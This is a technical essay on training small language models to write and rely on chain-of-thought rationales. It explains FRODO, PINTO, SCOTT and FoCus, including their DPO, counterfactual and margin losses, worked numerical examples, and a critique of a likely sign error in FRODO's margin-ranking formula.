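Paul and colleagues trained on rationales written by GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) for four question sets: StrategyQA (yes/no questions), QuaRel (two answer options), OpenBookQA (four) and QASC (eight). They kept only the questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly.

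Some of the published rationales show the limits of this filter. A QASC question asks what type of water formation clouds form, and the dataset's answer is "beads". GPT-3's rationale explains how rain forms. If GPT-3 then answered "rain", the filter would remove the example. For the StrategyQA question "Can I build a house on an asteroid?", the rationale claims that the house would have to withstand extreme gravity. Asteroids have very weak gravity, but the answer is still no, so the example would pass the filter and the student would learn to repeat the false claim.

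The filter is weakest when questions have few options, because a guess is then often right. GPT-3.5 answered 69.7% of StrategyQA's yes/no questions correctly. If it either knew the answer or guessed at random, it knew about 39% of the answers and guessed another 30% correctly, so lucky guesses would make up more than two-fifths of the examples that passed. On OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, it scored 84.5%, and by the same calculation lucky guesses would make up only about 6% of the examples that passed. The split between knowing and guessing is a simplification, but a correct yes/no answer is still weak evidence that the rationale was sound.

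A true rationale can also be a poor training example if it contains the answer. One OpenBookQA question asks where the circulatory system brings oxygen from, and the answer is the chest. GPT-3's rationale was that the oxygen comes from the lungs, which are in the chest area. Paul and colleagues' fine-tuned student models learned from rationales like this to copy the answer instead of reasoning to it.

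The fine-tuned students also wrote rationales that were incomplete or contradictory. One student, asked whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, wrote only that the game came out in the 1980s, then wrongly answered yes. Another question asked whether a kitten generates more or less heat when it scratches carpet, which is rougher, than when it scratches skin. The student wrote that scratching a surface generates heat, and then that scratching a surface generates less heat.

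### Showing the teacher the answer

If the teacher keeps getting a question wrong, the filter leaves no training example for it. A common remedy is to show the teacher the correct answer and ask for a rationale that reaches it. These rationales pass the filter, but Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* that training on them can make the student worse. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write rationales for 935 mathematics problems, with and without the answer in the prompt, and kept only those that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the same model on each set and tested them on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

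| Training rationales | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer hidden | 95.1 |
| Answer hidden, rationales shortened to match | 95.0 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to reason toward it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

The original model scored 95.2%, so training on its own hidden-answer rationales neither helped nor hurt. Most of the drop came from the instruction to reason toward the answer, since the neutral instructions lowered the score by only about a point. On AIME, a set of much harder competition problems, the gap between the student trained on hidden-answer rationales and the one trained on rationales written toward the answer grew from 16 points to 27.

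The harmful rationales tended to state the answer early, so the reasoning that followed probably did not produce it. When the model was given the answer and had to reason toward it, 47% of its rationales stated the answer in the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% when the answer was hidden. Lee and colleagues trained separate students on the early-answer rationales and on the rest, and the students scored 64% and 86%, respectively. On new problems with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on rationales written toward the answer stated its final answer early in 49% of its responses, compared with 37% for the student trained on hidden-answer rationales.

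Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge and science questions, where the model selects an answer without having to derive it. All four question sets in Paul and colleagues' main results also have fixed options, so accuracy on them might not reveal this kind of damage.

### FRODO's preference pairs

FRODO's first model learns from rationales to avoid as well as rationales to copy. Paul and colleagues wrote a few correct and incorrect rationales by hand, then used them as examples in a prompt for a GPT-3 model, which wrote the rest. To get counterfactual rationales, they gave GPT-3 a question with its correct answer and asked for steps that could lead to a different outcome, sampling two rationales for each training question. They also collected irrelevant rationales, which state facts about the correct answer that do not help establish it.

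Each pair contains a correct rationale and either a counterfactual or an irrelevant one. The data contain 5,492 rationales of each of the three kinds for StrategyQA, 8,203 for QuaRel, 20,138 for OpenBookQA and 19,935 for QASC.

The paper's causal analysis includes similar counterfactual rationales. One question is whether members of the Green Party of England and Wales can vote in the USA. The correct rationale is that the party is not registered in the USA and that people who live in England cannot vote in the USA. The counterfactual rationale reverses both statements. An irrelevant rationale might describe the party's environmental policies. Pairing the correct rationale with the counterfactual one teaches the model to prefer true statements, and pairing it with the irrelevant one teaches the model to prefer relevant statements.

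Not every counterfactual rationale is false, however. Another question is whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York City without a rest. The correct rationale gives the bird's range as at least 15,000 km and the distance as 7,670 km. The counterfactual one says that if the distance were more than 15,000 km, the albatross could not fly it without resting, which is reasonable for that imaginary case. A pair teaches the model about correctness only if its two texts differ mainly in correctness. If many of the training pairs looked like this one, the model could learn to avoid sentences beginning with "if" without learning anything about distances.

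### Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO

Training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to write rationales by SFT. The resulting model, $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, is both the starting point for the second phase and the reference against which DPO measures change.

SFT matters here because GPT-3, not the student, wrote the pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO for pairs sampled from the reference model. When the pairs come from elsewhere, the paper recommends first training the reference model on the preferred texts, which reduces the mismatch between that model and the source of the pairs.

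DPO starts from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to increase a reward while keeping the model close to its reference. For a question $x$ and a rationale $r$, call the reward $f(x, r)$. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best model for a given reward satisfies

$$f(x, r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(r \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $r$ when given $x$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The term $Z(x)$ would be very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible text. But it depends only on the question, so it cancels when one rationale's reward is subtracted from another's. The remaining term is the implicit reward. In FRODO it is

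$$f_\theta(x, r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(r \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. A rationale has a positive reward if it has become more probable since SFT and a negative one if it has become less probable. For a correct rationale $r_w$ and an incorrect one $r_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, r_w) - f_\theta(x, r_l)\big)\big]$$

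where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns the difference in reward into a probability that the correct rationale is the better one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

Paul and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25. At the start of the DPO phase the model is identical to its reference, so both rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +0.8 for the correct rationale about Vulcan and −0.4 for the counterfactual one. The correct rationale is now about 2.2 times as probable as before, and the counterfactual one about two-thirds as probable. Their rewards are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The gap is 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, and the loss has fallen to about 0.55.

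Training also gives more weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly. The weight is $\sigma(f_\theta(x, r_l) - f_\theta(x, r_w))$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in the example. If the gap were 0.3 in the wrong direction, the weight would be 0.57. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### How DPO can make a correct rationale less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so it can fall while both texts become less probable. The last row of this table shows an example with invented values.

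| | Log-ratio, correct | Log-ratio, counterfactual | Reward gap | Loss | Probability of the correct rationale, relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of DPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Intended result | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| Both fall | −1.0 | −2.2 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the preferred text. The researchers reproduced it by training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

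They trace this to how the model represents tokens. Each token has a vector, and training on a pair pushes the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Because "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share. Training along the remaining direction can make a token with the opposite meaning more likely. The displacement can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely.

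For longer texts, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the vectors that the model computes as it reads the preferred text, giving $H^+$, and do the same for the rejected text, giving $H^-$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point in the same direction. Pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

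*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses also falls on test data. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms experimentally that probability can move to responses that appear nowhere in the training pairs. A rationale writer could therefore produce correct rationales in different words more often, or make new errors that no training pair penalized.

Counterfactual rationales seem especially exposed to this problem because they can closely resemble the correct ones. In the pair that Paul and colleagues use to illustrate FRODO, both rationales describe Poseidon in the same words and differ only in whether Vulcan is the god of fire, metalworking and the forge or the god of the sea. This similarity makes the pair useful because it isolates the error, so filtering out similar pairs could remove some of the most informative examples. Irrelevant rationales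 should usually differ more from the correct ones, so they may be safer to train on. Paul and colleagues evaluate the finished rationales and answers but do not report how the probability of the correct rationales changed, so it is unclear whether displacement affected FRODO.

### Whether FRODO's rationales improved

Paul and colleagues checked by hand whether 100 rationales from the SFT model and from the DPO model were relevant.

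| Task | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRel | 74% | 77% |
| OpenBookQA | 54% | 59% |

These gains are too small to establish an improvement. If each percentage comes from a separate random sample of 100 rationales, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points for QuaRel and 14 for OpenBookQA. Comparing both models on the same questions would narrow the margin, but probably not enough to establish a difference of 3 points. Removing DPO lowered FRODO's accuracy by about 2 points on average, which is better evidence that DPO helped, though accuracy measures the answers and not the rationales.

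Even after DPO, 41% of the OpenBookQA rationales were not relevant. Paul and colleagues classify 40% of the DPO model's errors as invalid steps, which lead to a wrong answer, and 56% as "unnecessary steps," which do not contain enough information to support the right answer. A student model can make the second error without writing anything false, so training it to prefer true statements to false ones would do little to prevent it. Including irrelevant rationales in the training data addresses this error more directly.

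The DPO model's rewrites of the two faulty rationales are only partly better. In the rationale about the Illuminati card game, the model added that the game was discontinued in the 1990s, and FRODO correctly answered no. But the reference rationale dates the latest edition of the base game to 2007, so the added sentence is probably false. It does support the right answer, and this is what distinguishes correct rationales from counterfactual ones in the training pairs, so a model can learn to write rationales that support the right answer without learning to write true ones.

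For the kitten question, the DPO model wrote only that a cat generates heat when it scratches a surface. This removes the contradiction but doesn't compare carpet with skin, so it gives no reason to choose "more heat" over "less heat".

### Reinforcement learning for the same task

Three earlier systems that Paul and colleagues compare with FRODO also use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes rationales. Rainier (2022) trains its rationale writer with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and its answering model with SFT. Crystal (2023) uses PPO to train both rationale writing and answering. MARIO (2024) trains its rationale writer on several rewards at once with the Quark algorithm, and its answering model with SFT.

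Reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on rationales it wrote itself. FRODO's pairs instead contain GPT-3's rationales, which may not include the mistakes a small student tends to make. A student that contradicts itself about a kitten, for example, gets no direct correction unless GPT-3 wrote a similar contradiction. Reinforcement learning requires more computation, however, because the model must keep generating new text during training. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO partly to avoid this.

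Rewarding only the final answer may also do little to improve the steps before it. *FaithRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning aimed at individual steps. It defines a step as faithful if the evidence strictly supports it, so its measure is closer to correctness than to whether the answer depends on the step. The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% over training, while standard GRPO did not meaningfully improve it.

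### FoCus and training on the problem's conditions

*FoCus* (Lin, Sun and Weng, 2025) tries to improve rationales using only supervised data. It lists the conditions stated in a problem, has a model reason from them, and then fine-tunes models on the resulting rationales. In the kitten question, one condition would be that carpet is rougher than skin. A rationale that had to use this condition would include the comparison that both earlier rationales left out.

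FoCus defines faithful reasoning as reasoning grounded in the problem's conditions, rather than a justification made up after the answer. This definition concerns the link between the question and the rationale, whereas the swap test measures the link between the rationale and the answer. FoCus reports average faithfulness gains across four benchmarks of up to 22.95% for DeepSeek-Qwen3-8B, 29.4% for Qwen3-8B and 31.05% for Nemotron-7B. These gains do not show that the models' answers depend more on their rationales.

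Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tested that link by training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the FoCus method. Their overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines four measures: whether the answer changes when dots replace the rationale, early answering, the indirect effect, and the direct effect (smaller is better). Each cell gives the score before and after FoCus training.

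| Model | ARC-Challenge | StrategyQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.297 → 0.312 | 0.543 → 0.535 | 0.563 → 0.565 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.332 → 0.369 | 0.598 → 0.576 | 0.542 → 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.467 → 0.429 | 0.631 → 0.573 | 0.692 → 0.646 |

The score rose in four cases and fell in five, and most of the changes were small. Wang and colleagues were testing FoCus as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason than its inventors to make it perform well. Still, their results give little evidence that FoCus makes answers depend more on rationales.

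### Why a correct rationale may go unused

Wang and colleagues argue that FoCus mainly improves the quality of the reasoning, and that a model can still answer directly from the question without using that reasoning. The same is true of FRODO's first model. The DPO loss contains the question and the two rationales but no answer, so it can make a correct rationale more probable without changing how any model uses the rationale.

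On the kitten question, the SFT rationale contradicted itself and the DPO rationale left out the comparison, yet both systems correctly answered "more heat". Neither rationale justified that choice, so the answer probably came from the question, which includes the fact that carpet is rougher than skin.

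## Training a small model to answer from the rationale

In ordinary training, the question and the correct rationale lead to the same answer. If a model can answer the kitten question without the rationale, it makes no mistake for training to correct, so it doesn't learn to use the rationale. Researchers can change this by altering the rationale during training and requiring a different response. Paul and colleagues train FRODO's second model this way, building on two earlier methods, PINTO and SCOTT.

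### PINTO: lower confidence when the rationale is damaged

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses two models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, writes the rationales. Its parameters stay frozen during training, and its prompt includes seven hand-written examples of the format. T5-base, with 220 million parameters, reads the rationales and chooses the answer.

GPT-NeoX writes a separate rationale for every answer option without being told which is correct. For a question about what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, its rationales include one supporting a blotter and one supporting a shirt pocket. Wang and colleagues chose this design because rationales often give away an answer. If the large model wrote only one rationale, it would already have picked the answer, and the small model would only have to copy it. They assume that a model will have difficulty producing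 accurate knowledge that supports a wrong option, so the better rationale points to the right one.

The small model scores each option $a_i$ by the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{|a_i|} \sum_{j} \log P\big(t_i^j \mid t_i^{1}, \ldots, t_i^{j-1}, q, A, r_i\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $A$ is the list of options, $r_i$ is the rationale for option $a_i$, and $t_i^j$ is the option's $j$-th token. Averaging keeps long options from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities over the options.

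Training uses two losses. The first is the usual one, which raises the probability of the right option when the rationales are intact. For the second, the program damages the rationales in one of two ways, chosen at random for each batch. It either hides them, by blocking the model's attention to their tokens, or replaces 30% of their tokens with random ones. The target for the damaged case is softer:

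$$Q' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,Q + \varepsilon\,U$$

where $Q$ puts all the probability on the right option, $U$ spreads it evenly over the options, and $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1.

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and there are five options, the target with damaged rationales is 0.84 for the right option and 0.04 for each of the others. The model therefore still learns to give the right answer without a usable rationale, only less confidently. A model that ignores every rationale minimizes its total loss by giving the right option a probability of 0.92, halfway between the two targets. Its two losses then add up to only about 0.12 more than those of a model that matches both targets exactly. A model can also avoid this extra loss by detecting whether the rationale is readable, without following what it says.

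The table compares PINTO with three other ways of training T5-base. Each cell lists accuracy, then LAS, which measures how much a rationale helps a second model predict the answer. CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
| Rationales, ordinary loss | 59.5 / 18.8 | 57.1 / 1.5 | 56.7 / 17.0 | 37.5 / 37.9 |
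| Rationales, question sometimes removed | 59.6 / 20.4 | 51.5 / 0.6 | 57.6 / 18.8 | 35.4 / 37.5 |
| PINTO | 61.7 / 24.2 | 60.9 / 3.4 | 58.9 / 18.0 | 37.8 / 39.0 |

PINTO was the most accurate on all four datasets, though by only 0.3 points on QASC. Adding rationales with the ordinary loss did not always help, and on StrategyQA it was slightly less accurate than using none. When Wang and colleagues trained the models on one dataset and tested them on another, PINTO was more accurate than training with the ordinary loss in all five pairings, by between 0.3 and 3.9 points.

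When each kind of damage was used alone, hiding the rationales gave a lower LAS than ordinary training on three of the four sets, while replacing tokens gave a higher LAS on three of the four. Wang and colleagues suggest that replacement works better because it disturbs the rationale's meaning more.

They also tested whether the small model used its rationales. They swapped each test question for a random one, kept the original answer options, and had GPT-NeoX write rationales for the mismatched question and options. Given these rationales, PINTO lost 2.6 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 for the model trained with the ordinary loss.

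So PINTO depended more on its rationales, but its accuracy fell only slightly without good ones. Its LAS on CommonsenseQA was 24 points, yet rationales written for the wrong question lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points, from 61.7%, which shows why LAS cannot replace an intervention. The test may understate the dependence, because a rationale about blotters that GPT-NeoX wrote for another question could still help with a question about ink. PINTO also had little accuracy to lose, since T5-base scored 58.7% without any rationales, and the drop removed most of PINTO's advantage over it.

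PINTO uses the 20-billion-parameter model every time it answers a question, to generate one rationale per option, or eight for each QASC question. SCOTT uses the large model only to prepare training data.

### SCOTT: rationales that fit the answer

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) train a single small model, T5-3B, to write a rationale and then an answer. They first read 100 rationales that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA questions and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. They argue that a small model trained on such rationales learns to treat writing the rationale and choosing the answer as unrelated tasks.

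SCOTT's teacher is GPT-NeoX, which receives the question and the correct answer and writes a rationale for that answer. Lee and colleagues found that showing the teacher the answer can harm students in mathematics, but found no such harm on multiple-choice questions. All of SCOTT's questions have fixed options.

To get rationales that support the answer, SCOTT uses contrastive decoding. At each position, the teacher predicts the next token twice, once with the correct answer $a^*$ in its prompt and once with a perturbed answer $a'$, which is either a wrong answer or left blank. The difference shows how much the correct answer makes a token more plausible:

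$$G(t_i \mid a^*) = \log \frac{P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t_i \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt with its worked examples and $t_{<i}$ is the text so far. The teacher writes the token with the highest value of $\log P(t_i \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t_i \mid a^*)$, which is the token with the largest ratio of the first probability squared to the second probability.

One of the questions is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the answer is no. Suppose the rationale so far is "The", and the teacher is choosing between "back" and "spine" as the next word. The probabilities in this example are invented.

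| Next token | Probability given "no" | Probability given "yes" | Squared first ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| back | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| spine | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, "back", while contrastive decoding picks "spine". In the real outputs, greedy decoding stated that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, while contrastive decoding against the wrong answer produced a rationale about the spine supporting the body. Wang and colleagues' released code, *consistent CoT distillation*, subtracts half of the second log-probability from the first, which ranks the tokens in the same order as the paper's formula.

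Three annotators judged 100 StrategyQA rationales from the different decoding methods. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Decoding | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrastive, blank answer | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Agreement between the annotators was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.26), but the methods rank in the same order for new information and for support. Even with the best method, more than a third of the rationales did not support the answer.

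Contrastive decoding also favors tokens that fit one answer better than another, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. This helped on a question about whether the writer Sam Harris worships Shiva, where greedy decoding called him a Hindu and contrastive decoding called him an atheist, which fits the answer "no". But when asked whether a dozen pickles are good for hypertension, the teacher wrote that the recommended daily sodium intake is 2,400 mg and that a dozen pickles contain about 0.5 g. That is only about a fifth of the limit, so it does not support the conclusion that the pickles would be bad. The annotators still rated this rationale above the greedy one, which was about calories. The method should also favor words such as "not" that give the answer away, because they fit "no" much better than "yes". Such words could partly explain a higher LAS for these rationales.

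### SCOTT: a different answer for a different rationale

The student first learns from the correct rationales and answers by ordinary supervised training. Wang and colleagues then give the teacher a wrong answer $a'$ as if it were correct, and contrastive decoding produces a counterfactual rationale $r'$ that supports it. The student receives the question and this rationale, and training raises the probability of the wrong answer:

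$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The counterfactual loss is summed over only the answer's tokens, so the student learns what to answer after a counterfactual rationale but not how to write one. A tag in both the input and the output marks each example as factual or counterfactual, to keep the student from confusing the two tasks. The full loss is the sum of the supervised loss and the counterfactual loss.

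PINTO still trains the model toward the right answer when the rationale is damaged. SCOTT instead trains the student to give whatever answer a counterfactual rationale supports, so the student has to do more than notice that something is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested SCOTT on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, QASC and CREAK, a set of true/false claims. Students trained on contrastive rationales generally had a higher LAS, averaged over five runs, than those trained on greedy or human-written ones. Adding the counterfactual loss raised it further. All the distilled students had similar accuracy, which suggests that SCOTT mainly changes how the student uses its rationale. Paul and colleagues later found that a 3-billion-parameter SCOTT student scored 61.5% on StrategyQA and 65.0% on QASC, while the same model fine-tuned without written reasoning scored 63.1% and 67.8%.

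Two intervention tests support the LAS results. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced half the tokens in each student's own rationales with random ones and measured the drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA and CREAK. For the student trained on human-written rationales, the drop was as small as 1.1% on CommonsenseQA. Contrastive rationales made students more sensitive to the replacement, and the counterfactual loss increased their sensitivity further.

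The second test replaced each student's rationales with ones the teacher had written while seeing the right answer. Accuracy rose most for the students trained with the counterfactual loss. The practical benefit of a model that uses its rationale is that a person can correct its answer by correcting the rationale. However, the replacement rationales may state the right answer outright, so a student that copied its answer from the last sentence would also have improved.

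The student trained on human-written rationales was slightly more accurate than the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaker links between the human rationales and the answers, which let the student rely on patterns in the questions. They also found that larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS, and suggest that larger models are better at answering without the rationale.

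### FRODO's second model

Paul and colleagues return to two models. The second reads the question and a rationale from the DPO-trained first model, then answers. Its loss combines three losses with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}}$$

The language-model loss is the ordinary one. It raises the probability of the right answer $y_w$ after the question $x$ and a correct rationale $r_w$:

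$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w)$$

The counterfactual loss raises the probability of a wrong answer $y_l$ after the same question and a counterfactual rationale $r_l$ that supports it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l)$$

This resembles SCOTT's loss, which Paul and colleagues cite. In the Poseidon example, the model learns to answer no after reading that Vulcan was the god of fire, and yes after reading that he was the god of the sea. The counterfactual loss does not use the irrelevant rationales that FRODO's first model learns to avoid. They do not support any particular answer, so the loss would have no natural target for them.

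### Why the counterfactual loss closes the shortcut

Consider a model that ignores the rationale. It gives the same probabilities after $r_w$ as after $r_l$, because the question is the same both times. Let $p$ be its probability for $y_w$ and $s$ its probability for $y_l$. These are different answers, so $p + s$ cannot exceed 1. If the two losses have equal weight, their sum is

$$-\ln p - \ln s = -\ln(ps)$$

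If two probabilities add up to at most 1, their product is at most 1/4, with equality when both are 1/2. The sum of the losses is therefore at least $\ln 4 = 2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. This limit does not apply to a model that uses the rationale, because it can give a high probability to "no" after one rationale and to "yes" after the other.

| Model | P(no) after the correct rationale | P(yes) after the counterfactual | Language-model loss | Counterfactual loss | Sum |
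|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rationale, confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| Ignores the rationale, undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Uses the rationale | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On the language-model loss alone, the first and last models would do equally well. The counterfactual loss separates them by almost 3, far more than the 0.12 in the PINTO example.

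The limit still exists when the two losses have unequal weights, but its value changes. If the counterfactual loss counts half as much as the language-model loss, a model that ignores the rationale reaches its lowest total loss, about 0.95, by giving the right answer a probability of two-thirds. The weight therefore affects how strongly training discourages the shortcut. SCOTT's paper describes a plain sum of the two losses, while *consistent CoT distillation* has a separate weight for the counterfactual loss, which its training script sets to 0.5.

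The derivation assumes that the model has no other way to tell the two cases apart, but SCOTT's tags provide one. On a yes/no question, a student could learn to give the right answer when the tag is factual and the opposite answer when it is counterfactual. Both losses would fall to nearly zero without the student using either rationale. On a five-option question, the student cannot tell from the tag which of the four wrong options the rationale supports. A student that guesses among them on a new question would have an average counterfactual loss of at least $\ln 4$, again about 1.39.

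A related problem remains even with many options. Under the factual tag, the question always comes with its right answer, so training never penalizes the shortcut there. People would presumably use the student in this mode. SCOTT's intervention tests suggest that learning to follow counterfactual rationales carries over to ordinary ones, but the loss does not require it.

Paul and colleagues write FRODO's losses without a tag, but the wording of the rationale can still serve as one. If GPT-3's counterfactual rationales often begin with "if", as the one about the albatross does, the second model could learn to reverse its usual answer whenever it sees that word, relying on the rationale's style instead of its facts. A fairer test would use counterfactual rationales from a different source with different wording.

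A model can also satisfy the loss by copying the rationale's conclusion, which can inflate the measured indirect effect. To prevent this, researchers could remove the concluding sentences from the training rationales, or change an earlier step and recompute the conclusion.

The counterfactual loss is still more direct than a penalty on the rationale's text, because it measures what the model answers when the rationale changes. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) penalized unfaithful reasoning to try to make models rely on their reasoning, and found that rationales could comply on the surface while the answers often remained causally independent of them.

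### The margin-ranking loss

FRODO's third loss uses the model's logit for the right answer, which is its raw score before the softmax. Let $h_w$ be this score after the correct rationale and $h_l$ the score after the counterfactual one. Paul and colleagues define the indirect effect here as

$$\mathrm{IE} = h_w - h_l$$

Unlike the indirect effect in their causal analysis, this is a difference between two scores for a single question.

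A positive IE means that the right answer scores higher after the correct rationale than after the counterfactual one. The stated aim is to make this gap large. The printed formula is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\; t \cdot \mathrm{IE} + m)$$

with $t = 1$ and a margin of $m = 1$. Suppose the right answer scores 2.0 after the correct rationale and 1.5 after the counterfactual one. The IE is 0.5, and the printed loss is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The usual form, $\max(0, m - \mathrm{IE})$, gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

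| Score after the correct rationale | Score after the counterfactual | IE | Printed loss | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The loss as printed falls as the indirect effect falls, which is the opposite of the stated aim. It reaches zero only when the right answer scores at least one point higher after the counterfactual rationale than after the correct one, whereas the usual loss reaches zero when the correct rationale gives the higher score by that margin.

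The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign. PyTorch's standard margin-ranking loss is $\max(0, -t(h_1 - h_2) + m)$, where $t = 1$ means that $h_1$ should be higher than $h_2$. Adding the minus sign makes the printed formula match this one. Paul and colleagues report that removing the margin loss lowered FRODO's accuracy and its measured indirect effect. If the loss had pushed the indirect effect down, removing it should have raised the effect, so they probably trained with the usual sign. This evidence is indirect, so anyone reproducing FRODO should check the sign in the project's code, *Causal_CoT*, before copying the equation.

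Even with the right sign, the margin loss is not enough on its own, because it uses only the right answer's raw score, and raw scores can all shift together without changing the probabilities. Suppose "no" and "yes" score 2.0 and 1.0 after the correct rationale, and 0.5 and −0.5 after the counterfactual one. The IE for "no" is 1.5, so the margin loss is zero. But "no" scores one point higher than "yes" both times, so its probability stays at 0.73 and the model answers "no" whichever rationale it is given. The counterfactual loss penalizes this with a value of 1.31, because the probability of "yes" after the counterfactual rationale is only 0.27.

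If the counterfactual loss is already low, the margin loss may add little. For example, if a model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 after the correct rationale and 0.1 after the counterfactual one, the log-probabilities differ by about 2.2, well beyond a margin of 1. The margin loss should matter most early in training or when there are several options. It lowers the right answer's score after a counterfactual rationale without requiring the model to identify which wrong answer the rationale supports.

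### Following a false rationale

The counterfactual loss trains the second model to accept statements even when there may be good reason to doubt them. In the Green Party example from Paul and colleagues' causal analysis, GPT-4 and ChatGPT kept the correct answer after reading the false rationale, which Paul and colleagues count as a failure. They count it as a success that Llama-3-70B changed its answer.

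The albatross example is harder to defend, because its counterfactual rationale describes only what would follow *if* the flight were longer. Llama-3-70B still answered yes, as a careful reader would, and the analysis counts this answer against the model. Training on pairs like this one would teach the second model to misread a conditional as a fact.

A model that always follows its rationale can be only as accurate as the rationales. Suppose the first model's rationales support the right answer to 80 out of 100 yes/no questions. If the second model always follows them, it gets 80 right. If it instead used its own knowledge to reject half of the 20 misleading rationales, and still accepted all the good ones, it would get 90 right but have a lower indirect effect. FRODO makes this trade-off in favor of following the rationale, and relies on its first model to keep false rationales rare.

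The second model is also trained on rationales from GPT-3, which are cleaner than the ones the small first model writes when FRODO answers a new question. Training on rationales that clearly support one answer gives the second model little practice with rationales that contradict themselves or leave out the comparison, as in the kitten example. Neither of the first two losses specifies what the model should do when the rationale supports no answer, so it may well fall back on the question.

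### What two separate models leave unexplained

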